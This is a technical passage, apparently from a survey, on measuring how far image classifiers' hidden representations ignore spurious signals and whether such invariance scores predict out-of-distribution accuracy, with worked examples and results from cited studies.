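Kvinge and colleagues found a similar disagreement in image classifiers. They rotated images in steps of 45 degrees and compared networks trained on rotated handwritten digits with untrained networks, whose weights were random. In the last hidden layer, they measured how far each rotated version was from the average of all eight versions, and divided this by the typical distance between different images. By this measure, the trained networks were much more invariant than the untrained ones. But when they compared the predicted probabilities at the output, the untrained networks were far more invariant.

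This is probably because an untrained network gives almost the same probabilities for every image. Replacing a 3 with a 7 would hardly change them either, so a score for the stable signal would reveal the problem. The measures also disagree partly because the output measure didn't correct for how much the probabilities vary overall. The trained networks could still vary more at the output because their hidden layers were not exactly invariant.

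Comparing hidden layers and outputs is therefore more informative than using either alone. Some methods, such as the one in *FACTOR* (2026), use only outputs. That method applies several changes of appearance to a test image, one after another, then compares a network's predictions for each region before and after. This needs only one altered copy per image, but it can't show which change altered the predictions. It can also miss a movement in $h$ that is too small to affect the prediction.

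The last hidden layer is a reasonable default place to measure the response, because the network's answer depends only on this layer and changes in earlier layers are often harmless. For example, an early layer that marks the positions of edges should respond when someone rotates a photograph. Kvinge and colleagues found that conventional networks seem to become invariant to rotation mainly in their final layers.

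The choice of distance measure can change which network appears more invariant. Kvinge and colleagues compared conventional networks with networks built from a type of layer that responds predictably to rotation. The specialised networks were more invariant by Euclidean distance. They were also more invariant by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, but less invariant once the researchers divided that similarity by the typical similarity between images. This may be because the specialised networks kept versions of one image closer together, while the conventional networks moved different images further apart.

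The paired-change score uses squared Euclidean distance, which suits a layer that feeds directly into a linear one. Cosine similarity makes more sense if the next layer rescales every vector to the same length, because a change in length alone then has no effect. Either way, dividing by the overall variation is essential, because a network can shrink all its distances without changing its answers.

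A score also applies only to inputs like those in the test. In *Domain Generalization in Robust Invariant Representation*, Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2023) trained a network designed to keep information about rotation out of its representation. Although it had seen only the digits 0 to 4, its representations of the digits 5 to 9 were also robust to rotation, and a version trained on digits did well on pictures of clothing. But rotation is the same operation for every image, and there is less reason to expect a network that ignores the forest behind a bird to also ignore the hospital marks on an X-ray.

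### Average and worst cases

A paired-change score of 0.02 could mean that the representation of every image moves a little. It could also mean that 49 representations in 50 don't move and the other moves by the typical distance between unrelated images. The second pattern is more worrying if rare cases matter, as they might in medicine.

Suter and colleagues designed a score for worst-case robustness. For each value of the signal of interest, they find the change in the other signals that moves the average representation furthest. They average these movements, divide by the largest movement when every signal is free to change, and subtract the result from 1, so a score of 1 means perfect robustness. They applied the score to 50 hidden features, ten from each of five networks, using images that varied in shape, size, orientation and position.

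One feature followed the size of the shape almost perfectly. It ranked in the top 18% and the top 33% on two earlier scores of how cleanly a feature captures a single signal, but in the bottom 4% for robustness, because changing the shape's position or orientation could still change the feature's value substantially. The earlier scores did not reflect this because they measure the effect of one signal at a time, and some of the effect came from combinations of signals.

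A worst-case score, the largest movement observed, can only grow as a researcher tries more changes, and a single badly generated image can determine it. Reporting the average along with a high percentile, such as the movement that 5% of pairs exceed, still reveals most of the same risk and is less sensitive to one bad pair.

### Tests of dependence when there are no pairs

Researchers often have inputs with different values of a signal but cannot change the signal in a given input. In that case, they can test whether $h$ is statistically independent of the signal, either among all inputs or among those with the same label, depending on the causal graph.

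For a signal with a few values, such as land and water, a suitable method is to measure the distance between the distributions of $h$ in the two groups. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does this with a kernel $k(a, b)$, a measure of similarity that is close to 1 for similar vectors and close to 0 for very different ones:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = E\,k(h_A, h_A') + E\,k(h_B, h_B') - 2\,E\,k(h_A, h_B).$$

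The first two terms measure the average similarity of two inputs from the same group, and the last measures it for inputs from different groups. Suppose $h$ is a single unit that is on for 80% of waterbirds photographed on water and 60% of those on land, and the kernel is 1 when two units agree and 0 otherwise. The average similarity is 0.68 within the water group, 0.52 within the land group and 0.56 between them, so $\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 0.68 + 0.52 - 2 \times 0.56 = 0.08$. If the two distributions were the same, it would be zero.

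For a signal with many values, such as brightness, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) uses one kernel for $h$ and another for the signal to measure whether inputs with similar brightness also tend to have similar representations. Distance correlation makes a similar comparison using distances. It computes the distance between the representations and the distance between the signals for every pair of inputs, giving two tables. It then subtracts the row and column averages from each table and adds back the overall average. The mean of the entry-by-entry product of the two tables measures how strongly the distances vary together. Scaling the square root of this mean gives a number between 0 and 1.

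Such methods detect relationships that ordinary correlation misses. Suppose the brightness of an image is $-1$ (dark), 0 (medium) or 1 (bright) with equal probability, and a hidden unit is on for dark and bright images but off for medium ones. The correlation is zero because the unit responds equally to both extremes, but the distance correlation is 0.56.

We can judge whether a result could be due to chance by shuffling the signal values among the inputs and recomputing the statistic many times. If only 1% of the recomputed statistics are at least as large as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation. For the same-label condition, we shuffle only among inputs with that label.

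Passing such a test is weak evidence of robustness. With few examples of a rare combination, the test may miss even a strong dependence. Independence also doesn't imply that $h$ would stay the same if the signal changed, as Fawkes and Evans's result on changing answers shows. With enough data, a test will detect a dependence too small to matter, so the size of the statistic is more useful than the significance level.

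### Measuring the separation of causal and spurious parts

Some networks are designed to split their representation into a causal part $C$, which should describe the subject of an image, and a spurious part $S$, for features such as the background and lighting. In *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness*, Ness, Marijan and Bose (2023) measured how well four such designs separate the two parts. They trained each design on three image datasets, which gave 12 networks, and scored each network's separation as 1 minus the distance correlation between $C$ and $S$. They also attacked each network in seven ways, using small perturbations chosen to cause errors.

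| Design | Average separation | CIFAR-10 accuracy, normal | CIFAR-10 accuracy, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMA | 0.92 | 35.1% | 23.3% |
| CausalAdv | 0.82 | 80.5% | 45.4% |
| DICE | 0.42 | 79.3% | 39.7% |
| CaaM | 0.13 | 83.6% | 4.5% |

Across the 12 networks, those with greater separation tended to have a smaller drop in accuracy under attack, with a correlation of −0.82. The correlation between separation and accuracy under attack was only 0.43, which was not statistically significant. CAMA's drop on CIFAR-10 was small partly because it had little accuracy to lose. The −0.82 correlation also depends heavily on the three CaaM networks. Without them it weakens to about −0.48, which could easily be chance with nine networks. CausalAdv and DICE were trained on attacked images and CaaM was not, which could explain CaaM's poor results even if causal structure played no part.

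A separation score can also be high because one part contains very little information, since an almost empty $S$ will look separate from any $C$. In CausalAdv, the spurious part had a distance correlation of only 0.13 with the input image, and a network trained to reconstruct the image from it did hardly better than one with no information. As with the unit that records the day of the week, a second measurement is needed, in this case of how much information each part carries. Ness and colleagues did report this, but their outcome was robustness to attacks, so the study doesn't show whether separation predicts accuracy in a new environment.

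### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on $h$ to predict a chosen signal. If the probe does better than guessing on new inputs, $h$ contains information about that signal in a form the probe can use. Probes don't need pairs, but they measure something different from the paired-change score.

Suppose $h = (X_1,\ 0.01X_2)$. A linear probe can recover the mill's intake perfectly by multiplying the second number by 100, but the paired-change score for the mill is only 0.0003 because the intake accounts for almost none of the variation in $h$.

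A probe can also succeed because of a correlation in the data. If $h = X_1$, the representation contains only the rainfall. But rainfall and intake are correlated, so a linear probe trained on ordinary data can still explain a third of the variance in the intake. Training and testing the probe on data where the two signals vary independently would prevent this. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing. If wet and dry years are equally common, a linear probe can't predict $|X_1|$ from $X_1$ at all, although $X_1$ determines it.

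Information may be present in $h$ without affecting the answer, because later layers may not use it. To test whether a network uses the information, a researcher has to intervene, for example by replacing part of $h$ with its value for another input and checking whether the answer changes.

### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ordinary networks on data with known shortcuts. They then kept the hidden representation and replaced only the final linear layer, training the new layer on a small set of examples in which every combination of label and shortcut was equally common.

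| Data set | Shortcut | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Words such as "not" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | Groups mentioned | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

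Accuracy on the worst combination of label and shortcut improved on all four data sets, though average accuracy fell somewhat. The results were close to those of Group DRO, a leading method that trains the entire network with labels for every group. The representation already contained the information needed to recognise the birds, but the original final layer gave too much weight to the background.

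Another experiment supports this explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on images in which the background always matched the type of bird. On a normal test set, it correctly classified only 38.4% of the worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its accuracy on that group rose to 94%, about the same as for a network trained on balanced backgrounds.

These results are a serious problem for the idea that the representation itself must be invariant. In the harvest example, suppose a network has two hidden units, $h = (X_1, X_2)$. The paired-change score for the mill is 0.75, since the intake accounts for 3 of the 4 units of total variance. Retraining the last layer leaves that score unchanged, but it transforms the answer:

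| Final layer | Score of $h$, mill | Score of the answer, mill | Score of the answer, rain | Error after the mill buys nationally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights, ½ and ½ | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 3.75 |
| Retrained weights, 1 and 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

So a network can perform well in a new environment without an invariant representation. We can't distinguish these two networks by scoring $h$, but we can by scoring the answer.

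The best reply is that the new final layer needed data in which the correlation didn't hold. To get it, someone had to know what the shortcut was and label enough of the rare combinations. If the researchers had retrained on more data with the original correlation, the shortcut would have been as useful for the new layer as it was for the old one. An invariant $h$ protects against shortcuts that later layers might otherwise use, whatever data those layers train on. A high score for $h$ therefore indicates a risk that a final layer will use the shortcut, and the score for the answer shows whether the current one does.

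*GRIT* (2025) describes another way to use such a representation, which is to find the directions in which $h$ differs between the members of each matched pair and remove them before fitting a classifier. For $h = (X_1, X_2)$, changing the mill changes only $X_2$, so removing that direction leaves the rainfall, $X_1$. The direction in which $h$ moves can therefore be as useful as how far it moves, although imperfectly matched pairs may also differ in directions that the classifier needs.

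A new final layer can recover only so much. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half, as the shortcut, and a harder picture below. If the shortcut matched the label in every training image, the network misclassified every conflicting image in its worst group. They could still read the lower picture from $h$ when it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably when it was a car or a truck. In a different test, retraining the final layer raised the share of images that a network classified by shape instead of texture from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on images with altered textures raised it to 81.4%. The contents of the representation therefore still matter, even if invariance is too strict a requirement.

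### Whitening and the size of a signal

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method that reduces some networks' reliance on shortcuts without anyone having to identify them. It builds on the fact that training usually favours small weights in the last layer. Suppose the background gives $h$ a variance of 100 in one direction, while the bird gives it a variance of 1 in another. To have the same effect on the answer, the bird's direction needs a weight ten times as large, so a penalty on squared weights is 100 times as large for the bird.

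Whitening removes this preference. It rotates and rescales $h$ so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. The final layer is then trained on the result. On Waterbirds, whitening raised accuracy for the worst group by 13.5 percentage points over unchanged $h$, and by 23.6 points over standardisation, which rescales each activation separately but leaves the correlations in place. Whitening also helped significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. When Holstege and colleagues combined it with last-layer retraining on balanced data, it improved the results further on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on the other two data sets.

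The method assumes that shortcuts usually lie in the directions with the most variance. Holstege and colleagues suggest that this may not be true of words such as "not" in MultiNLI, which can also be legitimate evidence about how two sentences relate. Whitening makes faint signals easier to use, so it could do harm if the shortcut is fainter than the stable signal, as pixel noise may be.

These results also bear on how to normalise the paired-change score. The usual version divides by total variance, so the directions in which $h$ varies most dominate it. One can instead whiten $h$ first and divide by twice the number of directions:

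| Representation | Usual score, mill | Usual score, rain | Whitened score, mill | Whitened score, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(X_1, X_2)$ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| $(X_1, 100X_2)$ | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A linear layer can extract the same information from both representations, and the whitened scores reflect this because they stay the same under any invertible linear transformation of $h$. This partly solves the problem that networks with identical answers can have differently stretched representations. By the usual scores, the second representation is almost entirely about the mill. If training favours small weights, those scores describe the danger fairly, because the final layer will need much smaller weights to use the mill's signal than the rain's.

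The usual score is therefore a better guide to what an ordinary final layer is likely to use, while the whitened score is a better guide to what it could use. The whitened score is also harder to estimate. If $h$ has nearly as many directions as there are examples, some directions will have almost no variance in the sample, and whitening will magnify any noise in them. Holstege and colleagues limit this by adjusting the estimated variances before rescaling.

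## Checking the scores against accuracy in image classifiers

A network with a low paired-change score barely responds to a signal, but it may still be inaccurate in a new environment. To find out whether these scores predict out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, researchers have to compute them for many networks and test the same networks on labelled data from other environments. They have done much of this work with image classifiers because anyone can download hundreds of trained networks, along with test sets that differ from the training data in known ways.

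### Designing the test

The networks should differ in several respects, such as architecture, training data and training method, so that a single common cause, such as more training data, is less likely to explain the whole correlation. Thirty networks may provide little more evidence than six if they are only six designs, each trained five times from different random starting points.

Researchers should choose the layer, the signal and the distance measure before they look at any OOD results. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a prediction based on the geometry of representations is "only as predictive as the quantity it commits to". Trying five layers with four distance measures gives 20 scores for each network. If 20 networks are tested, the best of these scores will typically have a correlation of about 0.5 with accuracy, positive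 or negative, even if the scores are unrelated to accuracy and to one another.

The test data should come from real changes of environment where possible. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods of predicting OOD performance on 29 shifted data sets, using 1,444 networks. Most methods did well on artificial corruptions such as blur but much worse on natural shifts.

Yu and colleagues also explain why they prefer rank correlation, which measures whether the score puts the networks in the right order. The usual alternative, $R^2$, is the share of the variance in accuracy that a straight line explains. In one of their cases, a few very inaccurate networks raised $R^2$ to 0.91, although the rank correlation was only 0.48. In another, $R^2$ was 0.88 for a score that ranked the networks almost exactly backwards.

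### In-distribution accuracy as a rival

Any score has to compete with in-distribution accuracy, which is easy to measure and often predicts OOD accuracy very well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and plotted their accuracy on the original data against their accuracy on shifted data. They used a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On many of the shifts, the models fell close to a straight line:

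| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection of the same classes | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new collection of the same classes | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |

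A robustness score can add almost nothing on ImageNet-V2, where in-distribution accuracy leaves only 0.4% of the variance in OOD accuracy unexplained. It would be most useful for shifts where in-distribution accuracy is a weaker predictor. One example is Camelyon17, in which a network has to detect breast cancer in tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% in-distribution accuracy on this task had OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. The relationship between in-distribution and OOD accuracy was also weaker for some artificial changes to images, notably Gaussian noise.

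Partial correlation measures what a score adds. In effect, it uses in-distribution accuracy to predict both the score and OOD accuracy, then correlates the errors of the two predictions. With $s$ for the score, $i$ for in-distribution accuracy and $o$ for OOD accuracy, the formula is

$$r_{so\cdot i} = \frac{r_{so} - r_{si}\,r_{io}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{si}^2)(1 - r_{io}^2)}}.$$

Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.90 with OOD accuracy, which looks excellent. It also has a correlation of 0.95 with in-distribution accuracy, and the two accuracies have a correlation of 0.93. Then

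$$r_{so\cdot i} = \frac{0.90 - 0.95 \times 0.93}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.95^2)(1 - 0.93^2)}} = \frac{0.0165}{0.115} \approx 0.14.$$

In-distribution accuracy alone explains 86.5% of the variance in OOD accuracy, and adding the score raises this to 86.8%. Distinguishing such a small partial correlation from zero at the 5% level would take nearly 190 independent networks. If the correlation between the two accuracies were 0.80 instead, with the other figures unchanged, the partial correlation would be 0.75. The score's 0.90 correlation with OOD accuracy is therefore not enough to determine how much the score adds to in-distribution accuracy as a predictor.

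Controlling for in-distribution accuracy tests whether the score is useful to someone who already knows that accuracy, but it can hide a real causal effect. If ignoring background clutter makes a network more accurate everywhere, the control removes part of that benefit from the estimate.

### Effective invariance in 150 networks

An influential early comparison on this scale was Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*. They took 150 ImageNet classifiers, turned each test image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and compared the network's answers before and after. If $\hat y$ and $\hat y_t$ are the predicted classes for the original and turned images, and $\hat p$ and $\hat p_t$ are the probabilities the network gives them, the effective invariance is

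$$\mathrm{EI} = \begin{cases}\sqrt{\hat p\,\hat p_t} & \text{if } \hat y = \hat y_t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If a network gives an image a 0.9 probability of being a dog, and the rotated image a 0.4 probability, it scores 0.6. Deng and colleagues averaged this score over all the images in a test set. Across the 150 networks, the average had a correlation with accuracy above 0.9 on both ordinary and shifted images. When they converted the images to greyscale instead of rotating them, the correlation was above 0.84.

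Effective invariance doesn't measure the hidden representation $h$, which can change a lot without changing the score. The score also rises with the classifier's confidence, as well as with the steadiness of its predictions. Because the researchers computed it on the shifted images, using it requires unlabelled images from the new environment. Predicting accuracy there is harder with a score computed only on the original data.

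Comparing effective invariance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of distance between two sets of probabilities, shows the role of confidence. If steadiness alone predicted accuracy, this distance should have a strong negative correlation with accuracy. The correlation was −0.86 on the ordinary ImageNet test images, but it ranged from −0.30 to +0.13 on three shifted sets. The correlation between effective invariance and accuracy stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 on all four sets.

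A likely reason is that an unsure network's probabilities have little room to change. Suppose turning an image lowers one network's probability for "dog" from 0.95 to 0.80 and another's from 0.52 to 0.48, with "cat" as the only alternative. The second network's probability changed less, but its answer switched to "cat", so its effective invariance is 0, compared with 0.87 for the first. Hard images make many networks unsure, so the plain distance becomes less informative on shifted data.

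This result counts against the simplest version of the claim, that the networks whose outputs move least are the most accurate. It is weaker evidence against the paired-change score, which corrects for networks that give nearly the same output for everything. Average confidence alone did not correlate strongly with accuracy on the shifted sets, so confidence isn't a sufficient explanation. Checking only whether the predicted class stayed the same worked less well than combining that check with confidence.

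The high correlations are also weak evidence for a causal explanation. Nobody has suggested that ImageNet networks use the orientation of photographs as a shortcut, so ignoring orientation should not protect them from shortcuts. A common cause seems more likely, because 50 of the 150 networks had used images beyond the ImageNet training set, and these tended to be both more accurate and less sensitive to rotation. Deng and colleagues did not control for in-distribution accuracy, which had a correlation of 0.93 with effective invariance.

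A further comparison used versions of a single network, ResNet-50. Fourteen versions were trained on images altered in various ways. They followed a straight line relating invariance to accuracy on ordinary images and artistic renditions, but not on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because an earlier network misclassified them. Three versions trained on more images followed the line on all three sets. Deng and colleagues expect that networks built to ignore rotation might not fit the pattern either. If so, making a network invariant to rotation would not by itself make it accurate.

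The variation in the greyscale results across datasets fits the causal argument better. The correlation between greyscale invariance and accuracy was 0.94 on the artistic renditions, 0.90 on ordinary images and 0.87 on one version of ImageNet-V2. Colour is less reliable in paintings and video games than in photographs, so invariance to colour should be more useful on the artistic renditions. The differences are small but in the expected direction.

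### Neighbourhood invariance and its failures

Neighbourhood invariance ignores the network's confidence and uses many altered versions of each image instead of one. In *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance*, Ng, Hulkund and colleagues (2023) made ten altered versions of each test image and recorded the largest share of the 11 images, including the original, that a network put in the same class. If the network classified eight of them as dogs, the score was 8/11, or 0.73, whether or not that class was correct. They tested 4,644 models, of which 885 classified images and the rest classified text.

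The table shows how well the measure ranked the image classifiers on shifted data. The figures are Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A value of 0.72 means that 86% of pairs were in the right order. The last row shows a method that uses only the network's confidence.

| Change to the image | ImageNet variants | CIFAR-10 variants | Digits |
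|---|---|---|---|
| Random mixture of changes | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Moving the image sideways or up and down | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Erasing patches | 0.56 | 0.41 | −0.14 |
| Flipping and cropping | 0.69 | 0.37 | −0.32 |
| No change, confidence only | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The negative figures show the risk of choosing changes for convenience, since flipping or erasing part of a digit can make it unrecognisable. On the ImageNet variants, the best mixture was barely better than confidence, though the gap was much larger on ImageNet-A, where the mixture scored 0.59 and confidence scored 0.25.

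The training method can also weaken the relationship. Among ImageNet networks, $\tau$ was 0.76 for those with standard training and 0.65 for those trained with altered images or other methods meant to improve robustness. As with the ResNet-50 versions, a network can learn to tolerate a particular change without a matching gain in accuracy.

How well invariance predicts accuracy also depends on distance from the training data. In a simple simulation, Ng and colleagues trained 200 small networks to tell points inside a sphere from points outside it, using data from around one pole. The correlation between invariance and accuracy was high near that pole, close to zero an eighth of the way around the sphere, and negative farther away. Far from its training data, a network may give the same answer for every input, which counts as perfect invariance. Similarly, for the text classifiers, the measure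 worked well on product reviews but could barely rank the simpler networks by accuracy on sentences from medical notes.

The 2025 benchmark of Yu and colleagues shows how this measure fares on a wider range of shifts:

| Test set | What changes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 0.93 |
| ObjectNet | Camera position | 0.88 |
| ImageNet-R | Artistic style | 0.86 |
| iWildCam | Location of wildlife cameras | 0.54 |
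| CelebA | Gender no longer predicts hair colour | 0.03 |
| Waterbirds | Background no longer predicts the type of bird | −0.19 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | −0.51 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Patients' demographics | −0.79 |

The measure works on NICO++ but fails on Waterbirds, although both involve new backgrounds. The test images in Waterbirds come from the combination of bird and background on which networks do worst, so a network that learned to classify birds by their background will be wrong. Standard transformations, such as tilting the image or changing its colours, leave the background recognisable. A network that relies entirely on the background could therefore give the same wrong answer for all 11 versions of an image and have perfect neighbourhood invariance.

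Yu and colleagues also blame shortcuts for these failures. They divided another data set, PACS, into its seven categories and predicted accuracy separately for each. The rank correlations for neighbourhood invariance were between 0.76 and 0.85, so testing on a small part of the data doesn't by itself cause the problem. The exact negative figures are less reliable, because the 30 networks used for Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert were five copies each of six combinations of architecture and pretraining, and one unusual combination could change the ranking a great deal.

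### Class geometry during training

Two studies from 2026 measured hidden representations on the original data only. In the first, *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hazratian and Zia (2026) saved copies of a network, called checkpoints, as it trained on CIFAR-10. For each checkpoint and class, they built a graph by joining two images if each was among the other's nearest neighbours in $h$.

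They summarised each graph with two numbers. The one they call torsion is the logarithm of the product of the non-zero eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that describes its connections. They interpret a low value as a simpler class structure. The other is Ollivier–Ricci curvature, which compares the neighbourhoods of two joined images $a$ and $b$:

$$\kappa(a,b) = 1 - \frac{W_1(\mu_a,\mu_b)}{d(a,b)}.$$

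Here $d(a,b)$ is the distance between the images in the graph, and $W_1$ is the average distance the neighbours of $a$ would have to move to become the neighbours of $b$. If the images are 1 apart and the average move is 0.8, the curvature is 0.2. High curvature means neighbourhoods overlap, which Hazratian and Zia interpret as smoothness.

They correlated these and several simpler measures with accuracy on shifted images across the checkpoints:

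| Measure of $h$ | Rank correlation with OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| Torsion | −0.88 |
| Curvature | +0.68 |
| Average length of $h$ (feature norm) | −0.91 |
| Anisotropy, how unevenly $h$ spreads over its directions | +0.93 |

The better checkpoints had smoother and simpler classes by these measures. But the length of the vectors, which takes one line of code to compute, predicted accuracy at least as well as either graph measure. The comparison is also imprecise because the reported significance levels imply that the correlations came from different numbers of checkpoints.

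A larger problem is that accuracy usually rises during a training run, so anything else that steadily rises or falls across the run's checkpoints will be strongly correlated with it. If accuracy rose at every checkpoint, even the checkpoint number would have a perfect rank correlation with accuracy. Miller and colleagues found that successive checkpoints also follow the line between in-distribution and OOD accuracy, with an $R^2$ of 0.99, so measuring in-distribution accuracy might have worked as well.

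Hazratian and Zia used torsion and curvature to choose a checkpoint. Torsion selected the best one, with 89.75% accuracy on shifted images, but this was the last checkpoint in the run, which many people would have chosen anyway. Curvature selected a much earlier one, with 71.25% accuracy. On a harder set of corrupted images, the best checkpoint came early in training and had 33.0% accuracy, and both measures selected others within 0.6 points of it. This second result is more encouraging, but it comes from a single run.

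They also showed that shuffling the labels or rewiring the graphs made the correlations disappear or reverse. This is good evidence that the measures reflect how the network arranges its classes, but not that they capture more than how far training has progressed. One could test this by training many networks separately and comparing them at the same in-distribution accuracy.

### Over-compression and new classes

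Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) came closer to this design in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*. They trained several types of network on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates and other settings. All the networks had over 99% training accuracy and between 88% and 95% test accuracy. They then froze each network's hidden layers and trained a new final layer to recognise classes from CIFAR-100, which the network had not learned.

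They measured how much the images of one class vary in $h$. Their effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which a class spreads out, giving more weight to the images that matter most for separating the classes. A second measure, utility, lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 0 when each class collapses to a point. The theory behind these measures relates them to the number of dimensions needed to separate $P$ classes:

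$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\,D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\,(1 + R_{\text{eff}}^{-2})}.$$

$D_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective dimension, $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$ is the utility, and $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the spread of a class relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. With ten classes, an effective dimension of 10, a utility of 0.9 and a spread of 1, separating the classes takes about 56 dimensions. Halving the effective dimension halves the number of dimensions needed, so compression makes the training classes easier to tell apart.

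For new classes, the relationship reversed. Networks with a higher effective dimension and utility did better, while in-distribution accuracy predicted performance only weakly and inconsistently. This held across architectures and two training algorithms, and when the new classes came from ImageNet. But high dimension predicts better generalisation only among networks that have already learned their original task, since untrained networks have very high dimension and generalise poorly.

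The researchers then turned to ImageNet networks from a public library that offers an older and a newer set of weights for each architecture. The newer weights are always more accurate on ImageNet. The results for one network, a small RegNet, show how different the ranking can be elsewhere:

| | Older weights | Newer weights |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 78.0% | 80.9% |
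| Accuracy on makes of car | 53.9% | 40.6% |
| Accuracy on types of aircraft | 42.8% | 25.9% |
| Accuracy on breeds of pet | 92.3% | 93.1% |

Across 14 architectures and nine new tasks, choosing the weights with the higher dimension and utility was right in 92 of 126 cases (73%), while choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right in only 40. This is an exception to the rule that in-distribution accuracy predicts performance elsewhere.

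However, the geometry is a weaker predictor than these figures suggest. It favoured the older weights in 13 of the 14 architectures, and always choosing the older weights would have been right 85 times, only seven fewer than the geometry. That difference comes entirely from one architecture, a wide ResNet. The newer training methods may have both compressed the classes and harmed transfer, without the first causing the second. The rule also failed on the largest vision transformer, where it was right for only one task of nine. When Chou and colleagues retrained all the layers on a new task instead of just the last one, the older and newer weights were about equally accurate.

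### Comparing the old task with the new one

A score computed only on the original data ranks networks in the same order for every new task, so it can't rank them correctly for both the cars and the pets in the table. *Neural Coherence* (Guiroy, Richter and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using a few unlabelled images from the new task, sometimes only five.

Their method chooses among the checkpoints of a training run. At each checkpoint, it summarises the activations across all layers, once for images from the original task and once for images from the new one. As long as the two summaries change in compatible directions, training on the original task is probably still helping with the new one. If they start to move in opposite directions, the method selects the last checkpoint before that happens. For example, if a summary goes from 0.2 to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on the original images, but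 from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.3 and then 0.2 on the new ones, the method would select the third checkpoint.

Guiroy and colleagues report that this method chose better checkpoints than established methods when networks trained on ImageNet had to recognise foods, plants and animals. It assumes that performance on the new task improves up to some point in training and then declines, so it needs to find only that turning point, not the accuracy itself. It also doesn't require $h$ to be steady. The representations of the new images can change a lot during training, as long as they change in step with those of the original images.

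### Which shifts the causal argument covers

Hazratian and Zia's results favour simple, smooth classes, whereas Chou and colleagues warn against compressing classes too far. The results are compatible because they concern different shifts. Hazratian and Zia's main tests used the same ten classes as the training data, so a network lost little by discarding the differences between one bird and another. Those differences matter when a new final layer has to tell species apart. For example, a representation that ignores feather colour may work well for recognising birds in faded photographs but fail to distinguish a robin from a blackbird.

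Chou and colleagues also tested corrupted images of the original classes. On these images, the advantage of high dimension disappeared, and in-distribution accuracy was the best predictor, though not completely reliable. This fits the explanation above but doesn't confirm that simpler classes cause better accuracy on corrupted images.

The causal argument assumes that the relationship between the stable signal and the label, $P_e(y \mid s)$, is the same in the new environment. With new classes, $y$ is a different variable, and a signal that was irrelevant to the old label may be essential for the new one. The transfer results therefore neither support nor contradict the causal argument, but they contradict the broader idea that a representation that ignores more generalises better to any task.

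Arjovsky defines invariant prediction only for values of the representation that occur in more than one environment. If a corruption such as blur moves $h$ to values that never occurred in training, the definition places no requirement on the network's predictions there. If $h$ barely responds to blur, its values stay within the training range, and the argument applies again. A steady representation can therefore help even when the feature that changes was never a shortcut.

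| Shift | Example | Does the causal argument apply? |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the same classes | ImageNet-V2 | Yes, but no known shortcut breaks |
| Corruption | Blur | Yes, if the object stays recognisable and $h$ stays in its familiar range |
| A shortcut that reverses | Waterbirds | Yes, this is the central case |
| A new hospital | Camelyon17 | Probably, since staining and imaging differ more than the disease |
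| New classes | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | No, the label is different |

The strongest correlations come from shifts that don't break any known shortcut, where in-distribution accuracy is often an excellent predictor too. Neighbourhood invariance failed to predict accuracy on Waterbirds and Camelyon17, where the causal argument should matter most. But it doesn't test changes to the background behind the bird or the hospital's stain, so this failure isn't evidence against a score that tests those changes.

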